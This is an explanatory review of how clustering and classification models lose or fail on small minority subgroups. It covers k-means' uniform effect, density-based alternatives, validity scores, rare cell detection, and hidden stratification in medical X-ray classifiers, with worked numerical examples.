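# Minority subgroups in clustering and classification: why models fail on them and how to find them

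## What a minority subgroup is and why average scores hide it

A minority subgroup is a small part of a dataset, roughly 1 to 20 per cent of it, whose members resemble one another and differ from the rest. Examples include a rare breed in a collection of cat photographs and the patients in a hospital's records who have an uncommon form of a common disease. A model can fail on most of such a group and still get a high overall score, because the score is an average over all cases and few of them belong to the group. The subject lies between cluster analysis, which looks for groups in data, and robust statistics, which develops methods that still work when a few observations are bad.

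### Clusterers, classifiers and the numbers behind them

A clusterer is an algorithm that divides unlabelled data into groups. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Given photographs of cats and dogs, a clusterer would group similar pictures without predefined categories, so the groups might be cats and dogs or indoor and outdoor shots. A classifier trained on photographs that people had labelled would output "cat" or "dog" for each new picture.

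The loss measures how badly a model does on one case. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Most training uses a version that also depends on the model's confidence. Under the common logarithmic loss, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Standard training adjusts the model to make the average loss over the training data as low as possible.

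An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. A photograph of a Siamese cat has millions of pixel values, but its embedding may be a few hundred numbers, close to those of other Siamese cats. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two cases are. The Gaussian kernel scores two numbers x and y as exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how close they must be to count as similar. With h = 1, the numbers 3.4 and 3.6 score 0.98, while 0 and 3.5 score 0.002. With h = 10, even 0 and 3.5 score 0.94, so the kernel barely distinguishes them.

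### Majority, minority subgroup and outlier

Statisticians describe data that come from several sources as a mixture. For present purposes the mixture needs three parts:

p(x) = a·f(x) + b·g(x) + ε·q(x), with a + b + ε = 1

Here p(x) is the density of the data at x, or how closely cases are packed there. The majority has share a and density f, and may itself consist of several large groups. The minority subgroup has a small share b and its own density g. The outliers, which are isolated cases such as corrupted or mislabelled ones, have share ε and density q. Unlike an outlier, which has no near neighbours of its own kind, a member of the minority subgroup has many, so g is more concentrated than q. Relative size doesn't distinguish the subgroup from outliers, because a dataset can easily contain more stray errors than members of a small group.

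A small artificial dataset illustrates this. It has 900 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (the majority) and 80 from a normal distribution with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.3 (the minority subgroup). Examples involving outliers also include 20 isolated points, far from both groups and from one another. Hand calculations leave these out and use the other 980. The majority, minority and outlier shares are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 of the full thousand; without the outliers, the majority and minority shares are 0.918 and 0.082. The interval from 2.9 to 4.1 should contain about 76 members of the minority subgroup and fewer than two of the majority, so the groups barely overlap. The density of the 980 falls from 0.37 at zero to 0.013 near 2.7, then climbs to a second peak of 0.11 at 3.5, which 80 unrelated stray points would not produce.

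*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixture of the same form, with any number of genuine groups and an outlier share that may exceed the smallest of them. It drops the requirement that outliers be isolated, so an adversary may put them anywhere, including in tight clumps that can be indistinguishable from small genuine groups. Whether outliers are isolated therefore depends on how the bad data arise. The assumption suits random corruption and careless labelling, but it fails when one faulty instrument repeatedly produces the same wrong reading.

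A similar three-part division appears in real image collections. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, scored images by five measures of how well the rest of the dataset represents them, then examined where the measures disagreed. The "canonical prototypes" scored well on every measure. The "uncommon submodes" scored well on most measures but badly on one based on privacy-preserving training, which adds noise so that a model cannot memorise any small group of examples. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, these submodes included every 1 drawn with serifs. The "memorized exceptions" contained ambiguous and wrongly labelled pictures, such as a "shirt" that looks like a dress. The match with majority, minority subgroup and outlier is close but not exact, because some of the exceptions, such as boot-like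 sneakers, also formed clusters.

### Where the boundaries fall

None of these boundaries is sharp. In *Some issues in robust clustering*, Hennig (2023) knows of no formal definition in the literature that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster. The analyst has to decide, from knowledge of the subject, how small a cluster may be and below what density a point counts as outlying. Software settings also determine where these limits fall. For example, the detection method in *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) has a parameter k. When k is 10, as in one of the paper's examples, a tight clump of nine points is an anomalous micro-cluster and a clump of ten is an ordinary cluster.

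Whether a point is an anomaly depends as much on what counts as normal as on the cut-off. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point where the density of normal data is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 for the 980 points, practically all 80 members of the minority subgroup are anomalies if "normal" means the majority alone, but only about one is if it means the data as a whole. Usage in the literature therefore varies. The review reports that some researchers would call a rare cat breed such as the LaPerm an outlier among cats, though given enough LaPerms, the breed is a minority subgroup by the definition of that term above. The label matters in practice because analysts frequently regard outliers as noise and remove them before modelling, as the same review notes.

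Whether a subgroup is visible also depends on how the data is represented. If we record only whether each of the 980 numbers is positive, the 80 can't be told apart from the 450 or so positive members of the majority. The same problem occurs with real images. Ruff and colleagues point out that, in raw pixels, a dog whose fur resembles a particular cat's can be closer to that cat than cats of different breeds are to each other. A group that is compact in a good embedding may therefore be scattered in a poor one. The right definition of rarity can also vary between datasets. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) defines rare records by their labels, but in N2C2, a medical dataset, 354 of the 429 label combinations occur exactly once. Frequency could not pick out a rare group there, so the study used the number of a patient's co-existing illnesses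 instead.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that researchers should choose the grouping that serves their purpose and say which kind they are looking for. Anyone who claims to have found a minority subgroup should state the representation, minimum size and standard of similarity they used. The choice of grouping may also affect what can be done about a model's failure on a subgroup. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, suspected that the definition of subgroups is a key reason why methods for reducing bias work in some cases and not in others, and they tested this by systematically varying the definitions.

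### What an average leaves out

Suppose that each of the 980 points carries a label for a classifier to predict. Overall accuracy is the sum, over the groups, of each group's share times the accuracy on that group:

A = s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + … + sₖAₖ

Let the classifier be right on 98 per cent of the majority and on 50 per cent of the minority subgroup. Then

A = (900/980) × 0.98 + (80/980) × 0.50 = 922/980 = 94.1 per cent

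The classifier gets 40 of the 80 examples in the minority subgroup wrong. Its accuracy there is 50 per cent, no better than random guessing on a task with two equally common labels. This failure is not visible in the overall accuracy of 94.1 per cent because the subgroup is only 8 per cent of the data, even though it accounts for 69 per cent of the 58 errors. If the classifier had got all 80 wrong, overall accuracy would still have been 90.0 per cent.

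A subgroup's accuracy cannot be calculated from overall accuracy alone. An accuracy of 94.1 per cent on 980 cases means 58 errors, which could fall in any group. If all of them fall in the minority subgroup, accuracy there is 27.5 per cent. If none do, it is 100 per cent, and the majority's is 93.6 per cent. Finding the actual value requires counting the subgroup's errors separately, but information about who belongs to the subgroup is usually missing.

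Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the test data. If the same classifier is used where the minority subgroup makes up 40 per cent of cases, its accuracy drops to 78.8 per cent, even though it performs the same on each group as before. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) discuss this kind of change in clinical settings. Such a change invalidates performance claims based on the original population, and a detector built to flag unfamiliar inputs would typically miss it because the original population already included members of the subgroup.

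The same arithmetic applies during training. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) defines a classifier's risk on a subgroup as its expected loss there, and the average loss is the sum of these risks weighted by each subgroup's share. With 8.2 per cent of the weight, the minority subgroup has little influence on the fitted model when fitting it better would mean fitting the majority worse. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), whose title refers to uneven performance across unlabelled subclasses, gives a simple example in which a straight line separates two classes, each with a large and a small subclass. The line with the lowest average loss passes between the large subclasses and puts both small ones on the wrong side. A different straight line would have performed better on the worst-served subclass, so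 the errors come from minimising average loss rather than from the limits of a linear model.

One remedy is to give some cases more weight in the average. MIT's course notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* describe this option but say it often works poorly in practice. Weighting also requires already knowing which cases need more weight.

The 80 points would still be a minority subgroup if the classifier got them all right, but their size alone would not make them a problem. *Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) sets separate conditions for size and loss. The group must be much smaller than the dataset, and the model's expected loss on the group must exceed its expected loss on the whole dataset by at least a chosen threshold. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the excess in the worked example is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44.

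### The claim, and what would count as evidence

Most searches for minority subgroups assume that a model's most informative failures often lie in small groups of similar cases, rather than in typical cases or isolated oddities. A failure is informative if it was not already visible and if understanding it helps with other cases. Failures on typical cases already show up in the average. A failure on an isolated oddity, such as a photograph with the wrong label, reveals little about other cases. A failure shared by 80 similar cases is small enough to miss but regular enough to have a common cause. Isolated errors and small subgroups also call for different responses. *An outlier map for Support Vector Machine classification* (2010) recommends discarding erroneous observations or using a robust classifier, but reconsidering the model itself if the apparent outliers form a small subgroup. *Examples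 are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, applies a related idea to describing data, showing typical examples (prototypes) alongside examples that the prototypes represent badly (criticisms).

Some published results partly support the claim that errors concentrate in coherent subgroups. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) reports a network with 99.13 per cent accuracy on the MNIST test images. It misclassified 40 of the 356 images that a "commonality score" ranked as least typical, or 11.2 per cent, almost 13 times its overall error rate. On a set of cat and dog pictures the ratio was much smaller, with error rates of 20.5 per cent on the least typical images and 10.5 per cent overall. Manual inspection found rare subclasses among the low-scoring images. But isolated oddities also score low, so the figures show that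 errors concentrate in unusual images, not necessarily in coherent groups. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the network made about 87 errors in all, more than half of them on images that the score did not single out.

Carlini and colleagues provide less direct evidence from training. They ranked images from typical to atypical and trained models on 5,000 at a time. On two of their three datasets, the most useful images came from the middle of the ranking, but on MNIST the most atypical images worked best. This fits the idea that difficult but learnable cases are the most informative, although the experiment measured the training value of single images, while the claim is about groups and model failures.

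Better support for the claim would start with a group that someone can describe and that has far more than its share of the errors. In the worked example, the minority subgroup has 40 of the 58 errors, but it would have about five if the errors had fallen at random over the 980 points. The excess should reappear in fresh data that wasn't used to find the group, and it should shrink after a remedy aimed at the group, such as collecting more cases of that kind. The claim would be weaker if most errors turned out to be one-off accidents or ambiguous cases on the border between two labels, or if searches found equally persuasive groups in data where errors had been scattered at random. Showing that such failures happen often requires counting them across many models and datasets, including those where a search found nothing, because a striking example shows only that they exist.

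## Checking whether a clustering has lost a small group

A clustering algorithm can absorb a small group into a larger cluster and still produce a result that looks sensible. K-means, the most widely used clustering algorithm, can do this even on a good run, because the quantity it minimises can be lower when the small group is mixed with part of the majority than when the group has its own cluster.

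### How k-means loses a small group

K-means divides data into k clusters, where the user chooses k. Each cluster has a centre, which is the mean of its points. The algorithm starts from k initial centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of the points it has received, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. No pass can increase the sum of squared distances between points and their centres:

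F = Σ (x − centre of x's cluster)²

For two clusters with sizes n₁ and n₂, centres m₁ and m₂ and n points in all, Wu (2012), in *Advances in K-means Clustering*, derives an equivalent form:

F = T − (n₁n₂/n)(m₁ − m₂)²

T is the sum of squared distances from every point to the mean of the whole dataset, so it's the same for every clustering. To make F small, the algorithm has to make the second term large, and the product n₁n₂ is largest when the clusters are equal in size. With more than two clusters, the second term becomes a sum over all pairs of clusters. *K-means clustering versus validation measures* (Xiong, Wu and Chen, 2006) reported the resulting tendency towards clusters of similar size, which later papers call the uniform effect.

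The distance between the centres matters too. A small group survives if it lies far enough away, but the one in the running dataset (900 points around 0 and 80 around 3.5) does not. Isolating the 80 gives a size factor of 900 × 80/980 = 73.5 and a squared distance of 12.25. Their product is 900 and T is 1,807, so F is 1,807 − 900 = 907. A boundary near 0.872 instead gives clusters of about 728 and 252 points, with centres at −0.34 and 2.08. The squared distance falls to 5.85, but the size factor rises to 187.4, and F drops to about 710. The second cluster then holds all 80 members of the minority subgroup and about 172 of the majority.

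K-means moves to this answer even when it starts from the correct one. If the centres start at 0 and 3.5, the boundary starts at 1.75, halfway between them, and the upper tail of the majority falls on the minority's side. Those points pull the right-hand centre to the left, which moves the boundary left and brings more of the majority into the right-hand cluster.

| Pass | Boundary | Majority points in the right-hand cluster | Centre of that cluster |
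| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.75 | 36 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 61 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 81 | 2.65 |
| Final | 0.87 | 172 | 2.08 |

These are expected counts, so a particular random draw would differ by a few points. The usual protection against a poor solution, running k-means from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest F, doesn't help here because the wrong answer has the lower F. If the small group's mean were 5 instead of 3.5, k-means would keep all 80 of its members together, with only about eight members of the majority.

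With k = 3, the boundaries settle near −0.11 and 1.94. The right-hand cluster has about 104 points, of which 80 are the minority subgroup, and F falls to about 300. The other two clusters, of about 410 and 466 points, divide the rest of the majority. Setting k too high therefore finds the small group, which is lost when k is set to 2, the true number of groups, but it also splits the majority arbitrarily.

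### Measuring the uniform effect

Xiong and colleagues and later authors measure how uneven cluster sizes are with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. A CV of 0 means that all clusters are the same size. In the running dataset, the true groups have sizes of 900 and 80 and a CV of 1.18, while the k-means clusters have sizes of 728 and 252 and a CV of 0.69.

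In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, k-means produced clusters with CVs of roughly 0.3 to 1.0. In *Adapting the Right Measures for K-means Clustering*, Wu, Xiong and Chen (2009) cite a 95 per cent interval of 0.09 to 0.85 and give the example of a collection of sports documents whose true classes had a CV of 1.02, while the seven clusters that k-means found had a CV of 0.42. However, Wu's book reports that when the true sizes are nearly equal, with a CV below 0.3, k-means tends to make them less equal. In one of its examples, k-means moved 106 points from a stick-shaped group of 500 to a round group of 500, because the gain from greater distance between the centres outweighed the loss from less balanced sizes.

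A large change in CV is a warning, but a small change doesn't show that the clustering is right, because clusters can have the correct sizes and the wrong members. The comparison also requires the true sizes, so it is useful for testing algorithms on labelled data but much less useful for finding a group that nobody has labelled.

Simulations with known groups show the same dependence on balance. *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) generated 200 points in three clusters and varied the cluster sizes while holding the separation fixed. K-means made fewer errors as the sizes became more equal. At the most extreme imbalance, even the paper's own method recovered the exact clusters less than half the time.

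### How other clusterers lose small groups

Fuzzy c-means gives each point a degree of membership in every cluster. With two clusters, a point at distances d₁ and d₂ from the centres has this membership in the second:

u = 1/(1 + (d₂/d₁)^(2/(m − 1)))

The setting m, called the fuzzifier, must exceed 1, and higher values spread membership more evenly across clusters. Each centre is the mean of all the points, weighted by membership to the power m. Suppose m is 2 and the centres start at 0 and 3.5. A majority point at 1 then has a membership of 0.14 in the small group's cluster, and even a point at −2 has 0.12. Each of the 900 majority points pulls only weakly on the small group's centre, but their pulls add up. *Fuzzifier Selection in Fuzzy C-Means from Cluster Size Distribution Perspective* (Zhou and Yang, 2019) found that small clusters tended to merge with parts of larger ones as m rose,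 and that the common default of 2 was a poor choice for many datasets with very uneven cluster sizes. *Effect of cluster size distribution on clustering* (2020) found a stronger uniform effect in fuzzy c-means than in k-means.

A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as a mix of normal distributions and estimates the share, mean and spread of each. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (Yudong He, 2024) shows that k-means corresponds to a restricted version in which every component has the same spread and each point belongs wholly to one component. Without those restrictions, a model with the correct shares and spreads puts the boundary between the groups in the running dataset near 2.80, with only about three of the 980 points on the wrong side.

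The mixture model can still lose the group when its assumptions fail. If the majority is skewed, a second component may improve the fit more by covering the majority's long tail than by covering the group of 80. Outliers can have the same effect. Fitting maximises the log-likelihood, and under a normal distribution, a point ten standard deviations from the mean contributes 50 less to it than a point at the mean. With only two components, one may therefore spread out to cover the 20 outliers, leaving the other to cover both real groups.

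DBSCAN, the best-known density method, requires a radius and a minimum number of points instead of a number of clusters. A point with at least the minimum number of neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point, and DBSCAN labels the rest as noise. In the running dataset, a radius of 0.1 and a minimum of 10 should separate the two groups. If the minimum rises to 40, the whole minority subgroup becomes noise, because even at its centre only about 21 points lie within the radius. If the minimum stays at 10 but the radius grows to 0.5, the groups merge, because about 22 points lie within the radius even in the sparsest part of the gap.

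Mean shift also uses density. It repeatedly moves each point to a weighted average of its neighbours, so that points climb towards local peaks in the estimated density (Lapidot, Sepulcre and Trigano, 2025, *Stochastic mean-shift clustering*). Points that reach the same peak form a cluster. The bandwidth determines whether a small group has its own peak. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.5, the running dataset keeps its second peak at about 3.5. With a bandwidth of 1, that peak disappears and all 980 points move to the peak near zero.

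Hierarchical methods build clusters by repeatedly joining the closest pair, and some of them don't tend toward equal sizes. *A Data Distribution View of Clustering Algorithms* reports CVs of 1.0 to 2.5 for UPGMA, a hierarchical method that measures closeness by average distance. Such a method can keep a small group, but it can also put a few stray points in their own cluster. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, argues that the choice of method should depend on the task, and some tasks, such as drawing school districts, call for balanced clusters.

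### Why the usual scores can miss the loss

When the true classes are known, analysts often score a clustering by its purity, the share of points that have the most common label in their cluster. For the k-means result with k = 2, the majority class is the most common in both clusters, so purity is 900/980, or 91.8 per cent, the same as if all 980 points were in a single cluster.

Entropy measures how mixed the labels are within each cluster, and is 0 when every cluster contains only one label. It has a related weakness, which Wu and colleagues demonstrate with 50 documents in five classes of 30, 2, 6, 10 and 2. One clustering has five equal clusters, splitting the largest class into three and putting both classes of 2 in a cluster dominated by another class. The other has uneven clusters, and a different class is the most common in each.

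| Score | Better when | Equal clusters, two classes lost | Uneven clusters, all classes visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | Lower | 0.274 | 0.396 |
| Purity | Higher | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Mutual information | Higher | 1.371 | 1.249 |
| Variation of information | Lower | 1.225 | 0.822 |
| Van Dongen criterion | Lower | 0.240 | 0.100 |

The first three scores favour the clustering that loses two classes because they measure only how mixed each cluster is, so they don't penalise cutting a large class into pure pieces. The last two also penalise scattering a class over several clusters. *External validation measures for K-means clustering* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2009) reports a separate comparison of eight scores, in which only these two and the Mirkin metric, which counts disagreements over pairs of points, detected the uniform effect.

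The silhouette can be computed without labels. For each point it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The average over all points runs from −1 to 1, and analysts commonly read a value above 0.5 as a sign of reasonable structure. In the running dataset, this average is about 0.57 both for k = 2, which loses the small group, and for k = 3, which keeps it. The correct division scores higher, at about 0.66, but k-means doesn't produce it for either value of k, so the analyst never sees that score.

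A more direct check is to look inside each cluster. The k-means cluster of 252 points contains the dip in density near 2.7 that separates the two groups. No single plot would show such a dip in data with many dimensions, but an analyst can split each cluster again and check whether a gap separates the parts.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ask for too many clusters and then merge those that belong together. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (Brodinova, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three groups of different sizes. K-means with k = 3 assigned part of the large group to the smaller ones. With k = 6, it isolated both small groups and split the large one into four. The paper's algorithm, IClust, then finds the closest pair of points between the two closest clusters. It merges the clusters only if each of those points has a similar local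 density to its neighbours in the other cluster, and it continues until no pair of clusters meets this condition.

The result depends on the number of initial clusters and on the merging rule. In the running dataset with k = 3, merging the two closest centres reunites the majority and leaves the cluster of 104 alone. A rule based on density might go wrong, because the boundary at 1.94 runs through the majority's tail, where the density is similar on both sides. More initial clusters would move that boundary towards the gap, but clusters that are too small give poor estimates of density. One published suggestion, n/4 clusters, would leave about four points in each. Merging can also be slow. According to He, the running time of many such methods grows with the square of the number of points.

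A second remedy gives more weight to points in small clusters when updating the centres, but, as He also notes, this gives outliers more influence. If each point's weight were one divided by the size of its cluster, an outlier alone in a cluster would count as much as all 80 members of the minority subgroup together.

Equilibrium k-means, the algorithm that He proposes, makes points near one centre push other centres away. It replaces each point's distance to its nearest centre with a weighted average, h, of its distances to all the centres, where the weights fall off exponentially at a rate α. Let d be half the squared distance from a point to a given centre, and w the weight of that distance. Differentiating the average gives the point's pull on the centre:

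w[1 − α(d − h)]

The pull is negative when d exceeds h by more than 1/α. With α = 1 and centres at 0 and 3.5, a majority point at 1 has a pull of about −0.10 on the small group's centre. Under fuzzy c-means, the same point attracts that centre. Large clusters contain more points, so they repel more strongly. In He's tests on 4 synthetic and 16 real datasets, the method matched its competitors on balanced data and clearly beat them on imbalanced data. The user still has to choose α and the number of clusters.

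Some fast versions of k-means lose small groups because they delete small clusters on purpose. One, e-means, regularly removes any cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of points and uses its centre to split a large cluster. *Small Is Not Dead* (Weiss, 2026) proposes removing such a cluster only if its centre is also close to another centre, with a squared distance of at most four times the current mean squared error. In a test with 20 groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80, the original rule removed the centres of all three small groups in each of ten runs, and the new rule kept them all. On three real datasets with small isolated groups, the new rule cut the error by roughly 10 to 80 per cent, with no measurable increase in running time.

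The groups of 80 in that test each make up 0.2 per cent of the data. A group is at risk from the original rule only if its share is below 0.1/k, so the minority subgroup in the running dataset, at 8.2 per cent, would be safe with k = 2. But the new rule wouldn't protect it from the uniform effect, because it stops a centre from being deleted but not from drifting into the majority. Weiss also identifies two weaknesses: the rule ignores how much a split elsewhere would have reduced the error, and it applies one scale of distance to the whole dataset.

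Protecting a clustering against outliers can also prevent a small group from forming its own cluster. Blanchard, Jaffe and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering*, show that in data with very heavy tails, one extreme value can end up in a cluster of its own and make all the centres unreliable. They recommend requiring a minimum number of points in every cluster. In the running dataset, a minimum of 10 per cent would stop a lone outlier from forming a cluster, but it would also rule out a cluster containing only the 80. Trimming, which leaves out the worst-fitted cases, has a similar problem.

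### Rare cell types

Biologists face this problem when they look for rare cell types. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of many genes in each of thousands of cells, and clustering these measurements helps identify the cell types. According to *BayesRare*, rare cells typically make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so a clustering can miss them and still have high accuracy.

Benchmarks therefore often use the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged cells that are rare, and recall is the share of rare cells that the method flags. On the running dataset, the cluster containing the 80 has perfect recall with either value of k, but its precision is 32 per cent with k = 2 and 77 per cent with k = 3, giving F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.87.

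*Cell neighborhood topology directs rare cell population identification* compared its own method, RareQ, with seven others on 150 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 cells of 5 to 15 types sampled from real blood data. RareQ had the highest F1 scores. It beat the second-best method, scCAD, by 3 per cent in the first experiment, and CellSIUS, which came second in the next experiment, by 7 per cent. In the third, its lead over the second-best method ranged from 2 to 13 per cent across four rare types. The ranking of the other methods therefore depended on the data. RareQ's developers ran the comparison themselves.

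*Revealing the Best Strategies for Rare Cell Type Detection* found that the most accurate and stable way to handle several samples was to pool them after correcting for technical differences between batches, and that scCAD was the most robust method. Pooling helps with small groups because five rare cells in each of ten samples become a group of 50. But it works only if the rare cells resemble one another, and *REACH*, a benchmark for rare cancer cells, warns that malignant cells may not share a single pattern of gene activity.

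## Checking whether a classifier fails on a small group

A classifier learns from labels, but one label can cover several kinds of case. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. If the labels don't distinguish these kinds, an ordinary test won't show that the classifier does badly on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem hidden stratification and measured it in three collections of X-rays.

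### Why training can neglect a small group

In the running dataset, suppose the right label is "positive" for majority members above zero and "negative" for everything else, including all 80 members of the minority subgroup. A simple classifier has one threshold and labels every number above it positive. It makes the fewest errors with the threshold at zero, where it gets all 900 majority members right and all 80 minority members wrong. Moving the threshold above the minority subgroup would correct those 80 errors but cause about 450 new ones. The move would lower the average loss only if each error on the minority subgroup counted more than 5.6 times as much as an error on the majority.

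A more flexible classifier can avoid this conflict. One that labels only numbers between 0 and 2.8 as positive makes about three errors. But training has to find such a rule, and the minority subgroup has little influence on the early steps. Under the logarithmic loss, a case's pull on its own score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives the correct label. If p starts at 0.5 for every case, the majority's total pull is 450 and the minority subgroup's is 40, which is 8.2 per cent of the combined pull. Once p has risen to 0.98 on the majority, the majority's pull is 18. If p is still 0.5 on the minority subgroup, that group now supplies 69 per cent of the combined pull.

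Large neural networks typically reach 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on their training data, even where their accuracy on new data is often only 50 to 80 per cent (Feldman, 2019, *Does Learning Require Memorization?*). A network can therefore fit every training example from a small group and still fail on new members of it, because a few examples may not be enough to learn a rule that covers the rest.

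Training such networks to minimise average loss can still leave them much less accurate on some subclasses than the data allows. Sohoni and colleagues compared this ordinary training with a method that uses the true subclass labels to minimise the loss on the worst subclass. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, accuracy on the worst subclass was 60.7 per cent with ordinary training and 90.7 per cent with the other method. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the figures were 40.3 and 89.3 per cent.

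### The X-ray study

A medical classifier usually gives each image a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which an image counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of images with the disease that score above the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

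The best-known example is the detection of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a tube called a chest drain, so a patient whose X-ray shows a drain has usually already been diagnosed. To test an existing network for CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist mark which of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. The AUC was 0.94 for the 80 per cent with drains and 0.77 for the 20 per cent without. The network's positive results were correct 90 per cent of the time in the group with drains and 60 per cent in the group without. It was therefore less reliable on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

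The overall AUC of 0.87 did not show this. It also doesn't quite fit the other two figures, because if the study had compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.91. The three figures probably rest on slightly different cases or labels, but the discrepancy of 0.04 is small compared with the gap of 0.17 between the groups.

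The second test used a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 0.981 on 643 fractures. Sensitivity fell to 0.900 on subtle fractures and 0.911 on cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, the detector missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13 per cent of the total. The result for subtle fractures is based on about four misses among 38 cases. In a longer version of the study with the same title, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) add that the AUCs for these groups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. The gap was in sensitivity at the chosen threshold, so a lower threshold might have closed much of it, but with more false alarms.

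The third collection, MURA, contains X-rays of the upper limb, from the fingers to the shoulder, that radiologists labelled normal or abnormal during their work. The abnormalities include fractures, metal implants and degenerative joint disease.

| Task | Subclass | Share of cases | Result on subclass | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung | With drain | 80% | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.87 |
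| Collapsed lung | Without drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.87 |
| Hip fracture | Cervical | 13% | Sensitivity 0.911 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | Sensitivity 0.900 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtrochanteric | 5% | Sensitivity 0.957 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Abnormal limb | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |
| Abnormal limb | Degenerative disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |

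The MURA results are evidence against a simple link between rarity and failure. The classifier scored well above average on metal hardware, the rarest of the three labelled subclasses, and worst on degenerative disease, the most common. Degenerative disease made up 43 per cent of cases, which is too large a share for a minority subgroup. Among the hip fractures, subtrochanteric fractures, which lie lower on the thigh bone, were rarer than either of the two groups with significantly reduced sensitivity.

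### Four causes of failure

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four reasons a classifier may fail on a small group: low prevalence, poor labels, subtle features and spurious correlates. A spurious correlate is a feature that often accompanies a label but isn't part of what the label means, such as a chest drain in a patient with a collapsed lung.

They tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five equally common subclasses. They trained the network to predict only the broad classes. They made a subclass rare by removing 75 per cent of its training images, and they made its labels poor by giving 25 per cent of its training images a wrong broad class.

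| Accuracy | Original data | 75% of subclass removed | 25% of subclass mislabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| Their broad class | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| Mountains | 90% | 71% | 73% |
| Their broad class | 87% | 82% | 82% |

For mountains, mislabelling a quarter of the images did almost as much harm as removing three quarters of them. The broad classes lost only two to five points, since each subclass is a fifth of its class. Even with unaltered data, the worst subclass could be more than 30 points below its broad class, although all five subclasses were equally common. When the researchers shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66 per cent on average, so chance doesn't explain most of the differences.

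Poor labels are also a likely reason for the result on degenerative disease. Radiologists had marked only 60 per cent of these cases as abnormal, compared with 92 per cent of fractures, perhaps because they often leave out unimportant findings. If the test labels have the same fault, some of the apparent errors may be correct predictions. Label quality can't fully explain the results, however, because the network detected hardware better than fractures even though only 85 per cent of hardware cases had been marked as abnormal. Metal is dense and shows clearly on an X-ray, so even a few imperfectly labelled examples may be enough for the network to learn to detect it.

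Subtle features make a group hard to classify even if training gives it plenty of weight. In a skin-lesion dataset that Sohoni and colleagues used, the hardest benign lesions were those that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis. The AUC on them was 0.875 both with ordinary training and with an objective that protects the worst subclass, although changing the objective had raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 30 points.

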